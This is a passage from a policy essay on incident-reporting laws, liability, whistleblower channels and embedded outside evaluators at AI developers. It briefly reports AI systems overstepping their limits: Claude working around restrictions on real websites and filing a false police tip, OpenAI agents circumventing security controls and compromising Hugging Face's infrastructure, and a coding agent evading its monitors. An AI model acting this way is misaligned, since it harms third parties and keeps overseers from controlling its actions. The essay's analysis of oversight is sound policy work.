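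California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each incident it fails to report. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026). These fines are small relative to these companies' revenues, since a developer counts as large only if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

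Suppose an injured person has a $50 million claim against a large developer, and the developer's report would raise her chance of winning from 30% to 40%. Filing the report would add $5 million to the developer's expected liability. That is five times California's maximum fine for failing to report, which the developer would pay only if someone discovered the failure.

In practice, a developer may often be less tempted to stay silent. A claimant can usually obtain the engineers' messages whether or not the developer files a report, so a short report may add little to her case. A jury might also be more willing to award punitive damages if it learned that the developer had hidden an incident from the state. A developer benefits most from staying silent when few people inside the company know about the incident and nobody outside has noticed it.

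Smaller developers risk even less by not reporting. Both states require every developer of a frontier model to report incidents, but only large developers face penalties for failing to do so. A well-funded start-up that trained a frontier model and had little revenue would have to report incidents, but would not be fined if it didn't.

A developer may gain more by not noticing incidents than by concealing them. California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, while New York gives 72 hours from when the developer has enough facts to form a reasonable belief that one occurred. New York's wording makes it harder to delay reporting by keeping an investigation open. Neither deadline starts to run if the developer keeps poor logs and never finds out about the incident.

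Both states partly address this by requiring a large developer to publish a safety framework that describes how it will identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The developer faces the same penalties if it breaks its own framework, so if it promises to review its agents' logs every day, it has to do so. But the developer chooses what to promise, and a cautious lawyer may advise it to promise very little.

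### Employees who know about an incident

An employee can weaken a company's incentive to stay silent by reporting the incident herself. California's law protects staff who warn the attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. If an employee shows that her warning contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

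These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A software engineer who happened to notice that the coding agent's logs were missing might not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law could still protect her. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group of covered employees and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The law firm Davis Polk notes that New York's law has no whistleblower protections.

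California also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for such warnings. The developer must update the employee monthly on its investigation. It must also share the warnings and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any the employee has accused.

This rule works against compartmentalisation. It also increases the company's risk of punitive damages, much as forwarding the engineer's memo did at the stairlift company. But a large AI developer must forward a warning that arrives through the anonymous channel, so its safest course is to deal with the danger. The company could still discourage staff from using the channel, and the state would find it hard to tell whether staff sent few warnings because there were few dangers or because few of them trusted the channel.

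### Learning from incidents and punishing them

Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for AI because one system can rarely achieve both learning and accountability. Their examples are a voluntary system for learning, modelled on aviation, and another that lets members of the public report harm and regulators audit the company responsible.

California and New York have built reporting systems that mostly serve to hold developers accountable. Reporting is compulsory, the state knows who filed each report, and the attorney general may receive it. Other developers learn little from these reports, because California will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, starting in 2027, and New York will do the same from 2028. Neither state's law requires the office that receives reports to warn other developers about a fault that one developer has found.

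Accountability can also prevent harm. Wei and Heim cite another of Kesari's findings, that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. They suggest that the duty may have deterred careless practices. Having to report each breach gives a company a reason to prevent them, even if nobody else learns from its reports.

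A voluntary system for AI would face serious obstacles. American railways copied NASA's aviation scheme, and NASA received the reports there too. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought the scheme was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI is a better fit. Developers compete fiercely and already withhold details of their models and training data. Aviation's other voluntary schemes also rely on trade unions, which barely exist in the AI industry, and on a close relationship between the regulator and airlines. A similar relationship between AI companies and their regulator might worry people.

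Trout and colleagues still recommend a voluntary, anonymised database alongside compulsory reports of severe incidents. A body that does not regulate AI would run the database and accept reports from individual employees as well as companies. But they doubt that developers will volunteer near misses that could damage their reputations, and note that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information. If developers do withhold near misses, the database would depend mainly on reports from employees, as NASA's does.

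### Proposals to protect developers that report

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers share safety information with governments, independent experts and each other. They expected companies to worry about trade secrets, their reputations and whether competitors would take part. They also warned that disclosure might increase a developer's legal liability, and that a duty to disclose test results might deter some developers from testing rigorously.

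Their proposal limits what each recipient sees. If the coding agent's developer took part, it would report the incident to the government under its own name. Other developers and outside experts would receive an account of how the model had evaded its monitors, without the company's name or details of how it had trained the model. Only developers that contributed information would receive any. The authors admit that anonymity can fail, since a competitor may guess the company from the tests described in the account.

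Anonymity protects the developer's reputation more than its legal position. A claimant who knew which model had harmed her could still use discovery to request everything its developer had submitted. Kolt and colleagues therefore suggested that legislators create safe harbours, modelled on those in environmental and financial regulation, to protect companies from liability arising from their reports. Several of these researchers were working at Google DeepMind, which would benefit from such protection.

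The EPA's penalty discounts for self-reporting attracted mostly confessions to paperwork failures, and an AI safe harbour could likewise fill a government database with trivial incidents. Its effect on people injured in an incident would also depend heavily on what it covered. If it protected only the report, a claimant could still use the logs and question the engineers, but if it protected the developer from any claim over the incident, she would recover nothing, even if the developer's carelessness had caused her injury.

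Protecting reports from discovery may encourage people to file them. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept their reports out of discovery. But the physicians were predicting their own behaviour, and they decide as individuals. A company's lawyers may demand stronger protection or still worry about regulators and the press.

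Recent bills would protect developers that publish safety information in advance, without requiring them to report any incident. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the federal RISE Act, which would make a developer immune from some lawsuits over mistakes made by doctors, lawyers and other professionals using its AI. To qualify, the developer would have to publish documents explaining how the model works, what it is for and where it fails. Lummis argued that professionals could then judge when to trust the model, and that developers would know what they could be held liable for. Critics replied that the bill would shift too much of the risk to professionals and their clients in return for modest disclosure.

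A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have gone further by shielding frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of damage. A developer would have qualified if it had published its safety and transparency reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill, saying it would reduce serious risks while keeping AI widely available, and preferred consistent rules to laws that differ by state. Anthropic opposed it, arguing that transparency laws should make developers accountable instead of excusing them.

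Both sides mostly debated how much protection developers deserved, but the Illinois bill would also have discouraged developers from looking for risks. It would have removed liability for ordinary carelessness and kept it for recklessness, which usually means that the developer knew of a serious risk and ignored it. An internal warning would therefore have been one of the few things that could make a developer lose its immunity. A developer that published the required reports and looked no further would have been safer in court than one whose staff had found the danger and written it down.

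The RISE Act has a milder form of the same problem. A developer that discovers an important new way its model fails must update its published documents within 30 days or risk losing its immunity for the resulting harm, so a developer can avoid this duty by not looking for failures. Immunity would do more to encourage reporting if it applied only to developers that had searched for a danger, told the authorities and restricted the model.

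### What Anthropic disclosed in October 2026

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that its AI model, Claude, had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

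In July, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably wasted little police time. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and The Business Times's *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026).

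None of this coverage shows that fear of liability caused the delay. A developer may run a very large number of tests and can easily miss one web form among millions of recorded actions, so the case is better evidence of weak detection. If Anthropic had monitored which outside websites its models were writing to, it could have told the police much sooner, regardless of its lawyers' views.

California's law probably did not require Anthropic to report the tip. Nobody was hurt, and the model misled the police, not Anthropic. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also one of Anthropic's smaller models and may fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Even if the tip had counted as a critical safety incident, the two months it went unnoticed would not have broken the 15-day deadline. New York's 72-hour limit would have made no difference to those two months either.

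Neither state requires a developer to tell those affected, such as the police department. The developer reports to a state office and must alert another authority only when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. After a near miss like the false tip, the police depend on the company to tell them voluntarily.

Anthropic's report shows that a developer will sometimes publish near misses without any promise of legal protection. This counts against the claim that liability will always stop companies from volunteering evidence against themselves. But these incidents did little harm, so few people had grounds to sue. A better test would be whether a developer published an equally frank account of an incident that badly injured someone.

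### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident in July 2026 was more serious because it affected the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which runs a popular website for sharing AI models and data. In Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), Goli Mahdavi, a lawyer at Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, says hundreds of AI agents "coordinated, circumvented security controls and compromised third-party infrastructure." Newsweek also reported that OpenAI admitted its agents exposed 53 user images during research.

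Mahdavi's summary does not give enough detail to determine whether California's law covers such an incident. If the agents got past only Hugging Face's controls, the rule on deception would not apply, because it concerns controls set by the model's own developer. If they also deceived OpenAI's monitors, the incident might count, but only if the deception occurred outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A cyberattack without human supervision can qualify as a catastrophe under the law, but only if it threatens 50 people or $1 billion of property.

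Notification matters more when an AI system acts outside its developer's network, as this case shows. Hugging Face would need to know quickly which systems the agents had reached so that it could fix the vulnerabilities and warn its users. A confidential report to a state office 15 days later would not help it do that. Data breach laws may require a company to notify people whose personal information has leaked, but they were not written for agents that damage or probe a system without taking personal data.

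Mahdavi does not say when OpenAI noticed the agents or when it told Hugging Face, so her account is not evidence that OpenAI delayed or that lawyers caused a delay. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, who can publish their findings, although OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. These agreements could make some future incidents public.

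### How lawmakers have responded

In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) links the order to alarm over incidents involving rogue AI and says it revives parts of a bill he vetoed two years earlier. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight. Legislators returned in December and introduced bills that included independent oversight of frontier developers.

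If this kind of oversight led to minimum standards for monitoring, it could fix the main weakness that the false tip exposed. A developer would then have to keep logs good enough to find incidents, not just report the ones it happened to notice. A company that knew less would also no longer face lower penalties.

New York can collect more information about incidents without a new law, because the office that receives incident reports may consider requiring developers to provide it (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*, 2026). The office could ask when an incident began as well as when the developer discovered it. The gap between those dates, which the current form leaves out, would show which developers were slow to notice.

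Congress may override much of this. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act would block for three years any state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Newsweek, though nobody has formally introduced it. Both states let developers satisfy the reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard. Davis Polk observed that no such standard existed after New York's governor signed the final law in March 2026. If Congress blocked the state rules without writing its own, American developers could again decide for themselves which incidents to disclose.

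## What can an organisation change by itself?

Without any new law, an organisation can decide how to investigate an accident, whether to punish staff who admit mistakes, and who has to respond to a warning. It cannot decide what a court will see, because a promise of confidentiality to its staff or their union does not bind an outsider it has injured, and a judge can still order it to hand over the reports. Internal measures therefore work mainly by reducing employees' fear of their employer, or by ensuring that the record of a danger also includes a response.

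### Separate investigations for engineers and lawyers

After the stairlift rider's fall, the company could run two investigations. Its engineers would test the switch, describe the cause and the repair in an ordinary report, and send it to everyone who maintains the chairs. Its lawyers would hire a different expert to judge the strength of the rider's case, and would keep that expert's work to themselves.

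Lawyers restricted the findings of cyberattack investigations for fear of losing privilege, but engineers can share this report freely because the company never claims that it is privileged. The drawback for the company is that the rider gets a clear explanation of the fault from the company's own experts. This drawback is smaller than it may seem, because under *Upjohn* the company could not have hidden the underlying facts anyway.

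Courts accept a split between legal and ordinary investigations if both are real. In 2015, a federal judge protected most of the legal half of Target's investigation, noting that claimants could learn how the attack had happened from the other half. The judge still ordered Target to hand over emails in which its chief executive had updated the board, because they contained no legal advice. Clark Hill, the law firm that had to disclose its report in 2021, also said it had run two investigations. The judge in that case rejected the claim because there was no sign that the ordinary investigation had produced comparable findings.

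A company can also weaken the ordinary investigation by giving its engineers two days and the lawyers' expert two months. A company can check for this by asking whether someone could repair the fault using only the engineers' report. Small companies may struggle to pay for two investigations, and the lawyers' investigation has much weaker protection from disclosure if it takes place before an accident. The court rulings show that the lawyers' investigation can stay private, but not that companies with two investigations learn more.

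### Airline safety action programmes

A pilot who makes a mistake may fear punishment by her employer or the regulator more than a lawsuit by passengers. American Airlines, its pilots' union and the FAA began a programme in 1994 to reduce that fear, and many other airlines have since adopted similar ones. The three parties sign an agreement that sets out which reports they will accept and how far they will limit punishment.

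Suppose the pilot who flew 500 feet too low reports her mistake to her airline's programme. A committee with one member each from the airline, the union and the FAA tries to reach a consensus on whether to accept the report. If the members can't agree, the FAA's representative decides. If the report is accepted, the FAA doesn't fine her or suspend her licence, and the airline agrees not to use the report to discipline her. The committee can require extra training, and she may lose her protection if she refuses. It rejects reports that involve crime, drugs, alcohol, deliberate falsehood or intentional disregard for safety.

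Unlike the NASA-run system, which removes a pilot's name, this committee knows who she is, so it can retrain her or change the airline's procedures. But she has to trust people who could damage her career. That trust can break down, as it did in 2008, when American Airlines and its pilots' union let their programme lapse because they could not agree on how well it should protect pilots from discipline.

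The programmes produce many reports, but their effect on flight safety is less clear. In 2009 the US transport department's inspector general concluded that the FAA had done too little to look for national trends in the reports, and that poor guidance had left the programmes open to abuse.

The agreements also don't reliably keep reports from the families of people killed in a crash. After an American Airlines crash in Colombia in 1995, a federal judge in Florida gave the airline's programme a limited privilege, but after a Comair crash in Kentucky in 2006, a federal judge there refused to recognise a privilege for Comair's reports. A pilot deciding whether to report cannot know which approach a future judge will take.

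### Who decides what counts as recklessness?

Many hospitals and airlines have a "just culture" policy, which tries to separate honest mistakes from conduct that deserves punishment. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who helped to popularise the idea in healthcare, distinguishes three kinds of behaviour. In his account, whether or not the patient was harmed, a manager should console a nurse who picks up the wrong vial by accident, coach one who skips a check because everyone does, and discipline one who knowingly takes a serious and unjustified risk.

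A common way to apply the policy is to ask whether a similarly trained colleague might have done the same thing in the same circumstances. If so, punishing the nurse will probably not prevent the next mistake, and the hospital should look at its equipment or procedures.

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, argues that the main problem is who has the authority to decide which acts are culpable. The case of RaDonda Vaught, the Tennessee nurse convicted over a fatal drug error, shows why, because no hospital policy could have bound the jury or the nursing board. Vaught had overridden a safeguard on the medicine cabinet, and said that nurses at her hospital often had to do this. A manager might call that a bad habit the hospital had tolerated, but prosecutors called it reckless. Her hospital dismissed her. State licensing officials decided in 2018 to take no action, then reopened the case, and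 the nursing board revoked her licence in 2021.

An organisation can make its own decisions more predictable by having a panel that includes the nurse's peers classify her behaviour, much as the airline committees do. But the classification creates a record, so if the panel decides that the nurse was following a bad habit that managers had tolerated, it protects her job but also gives the patient's lawyer evidence against the hospital.

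There is little evidence that just culture policies have greatly reduced staff's fear of punishment. In a large national survey by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, about 44% of hospital staff's answers to questions about punishment for mistakes were positive in 2008, compared with 47% in 2018. The comparison is rough because the participating hospitals changed over time, but staff's expectations seem to have changed very little during a decade in which just culture became popular.

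### Hospitals that admit mistakes and offer money

Hospitals have traditionally responded to a serious error by saying little and waiting for a claim. Under a disclosure-and-compensation programme, the hospital tells the patient what happened, investigates, and explains the findings. If its care was unreasonable, it apologises and offers compensation before anyone sues. This could reduce staff's fear of a lawsuit, and a report is no longer the only way the patient might learn of the error.

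The University of Michigan's health system began a medical error disclosure programme in 2001. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) compares claims against the health system before and after the change, using records from 1995 to 2007.

| Outcome at Michigan | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 7.03 | 4.52 | −36% |
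| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 2.13 | 0.75 | −65% |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years | −30% |

The average monthly cost of liability fell by about 59%, but the study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years of the study. The University of Michigan's health system also employed its doctors and insured itself, so it could decide on its own to admit fault and pay.

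*Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) later provided a better test by comparing trends at four Massachusetts hospitals that had a programme with trends at similar hospitals that did not. New claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four. Other outcomes, such as the time taken to resolve claims, did not change significantly, and liability did not get worse at any of them. Most hospitals may therefore save less than the Michigan figures suggest, but the fear that honesty will lead to many more lawsuits looks mistaken.

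One reason is that most events never lead to a payment. Mello and colleagues (2017) found that 91% of events in the same Massachusetts programme did not meet its conditions for compensation. The median payment for the others was $75,000, and only 5% of all events led to a claim or lawsuit.

Neither of the claims studies measured whether staff reported more. Lambert and colleagues (2016) measured reporting at an Illinois hospital that adopted a similar programme, and found that incident reports nearly doubled while claims fell by about half. The hospital changed several things at once, including how it investigated incidents, so it is hard to know how much of the increase came from reduced fear.

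Patients who accept an offer under these programmes usually give up the right to sue, and may accept too little if they have no lawyer. The programmes would be difficult for an AI developer to copy, because a developer may never learn who followed its model's bad advice, whereas a hospital knows which patient received the wrong drug.

### Getting a warning to someone who has to answer it

California's whistleblower rules cover only some of a large AI developer's staff, but the developer can open its internal channel to everyone, including contractors. A good channel lets staff bypass their own manager, report anonymously, and learn what happened next. It mainly reduces the fear of retaliation, though anonymous senders are easier to identify if only three people ran the test in question.

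In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed records from a large provider of corporate hotlines and found that companies whose staff used the hotline more had fewer lawsuits and smaller fines in later years. This doesn't prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits, because staff may be more willing to speak up at companies that are already well run. But it is some evidence against the advice to avoid lawsuits by keeping warnings out of writing.

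A reporting channel is of little use if the recipient can ignore the reports. At General Motors, one committee after another passed along the ignition switch problem. A company can prevent this by requiring every serious test finding to have a named owner, a deadline, and a written decision from someone with the authority to delay the release. The tester should be able to read that decision and challenge it.

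American nuclear plants have worked this way for decades, under federal quality rules. Staff report any fault, and the plant rates the report, assigns it to someone and tracks it until that person closes it. The system failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Staff had repeatedly reported deposits of boric acid on the reactor's lid, but managers did not find out where the acid was coming from. In 2002, workers discovered that it had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the reactor's pressurised water.

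The Davis-Besse nuclear plant had reports and a tracking system, so an AI developer that copied only those could fail in the same way. It would also need a rule that nobody can close a finding until a new test shows that the repair works. The finding's owner should not rate how serious it is, since an owner with a release to deliver has a reason to call it minor.

The rule does not reduce the company's risk in court, and increases that risk if managers ignore the finding, so a cautious lawyer may object.

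### Bringing in outside evaluators

An outsider with access to internal records can notice when a company's private account of a danger differs from its public one. In October 2026 Anthropic gave staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access that Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls employee-like. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. The company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

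Anthropic presented these redactions as narrow, but a company can remove a lot even with a limited power to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed three weeks later and examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and list much of what it could not discuss, so readers at least know that they are missing this evidence.

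The arrangement has already exposed one gap between Anthropic's public and private reporting. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR had read. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but said that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Without access to the private report, METR would have had much less basis for disagreeing in public.

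OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the lab's access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

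| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Continuing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Agreed topics, with six evaluators on site | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require some, but has no veto | OpenAI can request them for confidential information | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |
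| Other limits on publication | None announced for METR | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent proof, of what staff say | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. A short delay is sensible if a finding would help criminals, but it is harder to justify if people are already using the faulty model and could protect themselves by stopping.

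The terms are still better than earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account. Under the new agreement with Apollo Research, OpenAI cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also describes Apollo's right to explain publicly how the conditions limited its work.

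Evaluators may also withhold criticism without being told to, since those who need a company's permission to return have a reason to avoid offending it. In early 2026 METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot that let any of them withdraw silently. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its judgement.

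### Do outsiders make concealment harder or staff more guarded?

If METR's staff have seen a test result, Anthropic can no longer rely on its own employees' silence to keep it secret. A claimant could ask a court to order METR to produce its notes or answer questions. The redaction terms would not prevent this, because they are only a contract between METR and Anthropic. The judge could, however, restrict who else saw the material.

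The company's lawyers can respond to outside evaluation by keeping their own work from the evaluators. They have good reason to, because showing legal advice to an outsider can destroy its privilege. If serious test results exist only in the lawyers' files, the evaluators may never see them. Outside evaluation therefore works best when the company also keeps its engineering findings in ordinary records.

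Part of Transluce's agreement works against compartmentalisation. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee. If the findings describe a serious danger, the committee's members will find it hard to claim later that they weren't told.

It is less clear whether staff can speak freely to evaluators. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who says that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She thinks that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators can talk to staff, and says that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo Research, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive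 conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. But an employee who wants to raise a concern about her manager may not want the company to know that she has contacted an evaluator.

Apollo Research needs OpenAI to confirm what staff tell it, a rule that protects readers from rumours. The rule also gives OpenAI's lawyers a difficult choice, since formal confirmation of a danger would be useful evidence for a claimant. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo Research can report the refusal.

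Recent dismissals at OpenAI may have made staff more cautious. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company dismissed three safety staff around the start of October. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. The three wrote that their dismissals were making colleagues "afraid to speak".

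OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the AI safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to the evaluator METR. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, and other employees don't know either. Anyone unsure of the rules is safest saying as little as possible to an evaluator. OpenAI could reduce that uncertainty by publishing a list of what staff may discuss without permission.

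Evaluators probably make it harder to hide the records they can see, as METR's reading of the private report suggests. There is no comparable evidence about what staff tell evaluators. A developer could gather some by counting the concerns staff raise before and after evaluators arrive, and by surveying staff anonymously about what they had decided not to mention.

### A serious fault one week before release

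Suppose a developer plans to release a medical assistant in a week. A tester finds that when a user insists that a doctor has already agreed, the model recommends a dangerous dose of insulin in 14 of 200 test conversations, or 7%.

She records the prompts, the model's answers, the version she tested and the 14 failures. She writes that a user who followed the advice could die, because that is accurate and her colleagues need to know it. She does not guess whether the company would be liable. A colleague with no stake in the release date rates the finding as serious, and on Tuesday the company makes the head of the medical team responsible for the finding.

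The owner repeats the test and writes down three options: retrain the model, which would take a month; block questions about insulin doses; or release the model unchanged. The company's lawyers advise separately on its legal duties. The vice-president who controls the release has until Thursday to choose an option and give her reasons in the same record, and she chooses to block the questions.

On Friday the tester tries another 200 conversations and gets one dangerous answer. If 10,000 people a month had such a conversation, the block would have cut dangerous answers from about 700 to about 50. The vice-president decides 50 is too many and postpones the release by a week. The engineers improve the block, and 3,000 further tests produce no dangerous answers, so the true rate is unlikely to be above 0.1%, or ten people a month. She approves the release and records the remaining risk. An outside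 evaluator with access to the system could read every step.

A year later a user receives a dangerous dose that the block missed, and his family sues. The court can order the company to hand over the tester's finding, the owner's options, the vice-president's decisions and all the results, even if the company promised its staff confidentiality. The lawyers' advice would probably stay private. The family can show that the company knew of the danger, but the jury will also see that the company blocked the questions, delayed the release and tested again.

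If the vice-president had released the model unchanged to meet the date, the same record would be strong evidence for punitive damages, because it would show that she knew about a 7% failure rate and accepted it. Without the rule, the tester might have mentioned the fault to her manager in the corridor, and the family would have had to rely on what the two of them remembered. The company would have been safer in court, but the vice-president might never have heard about the insulin doses.
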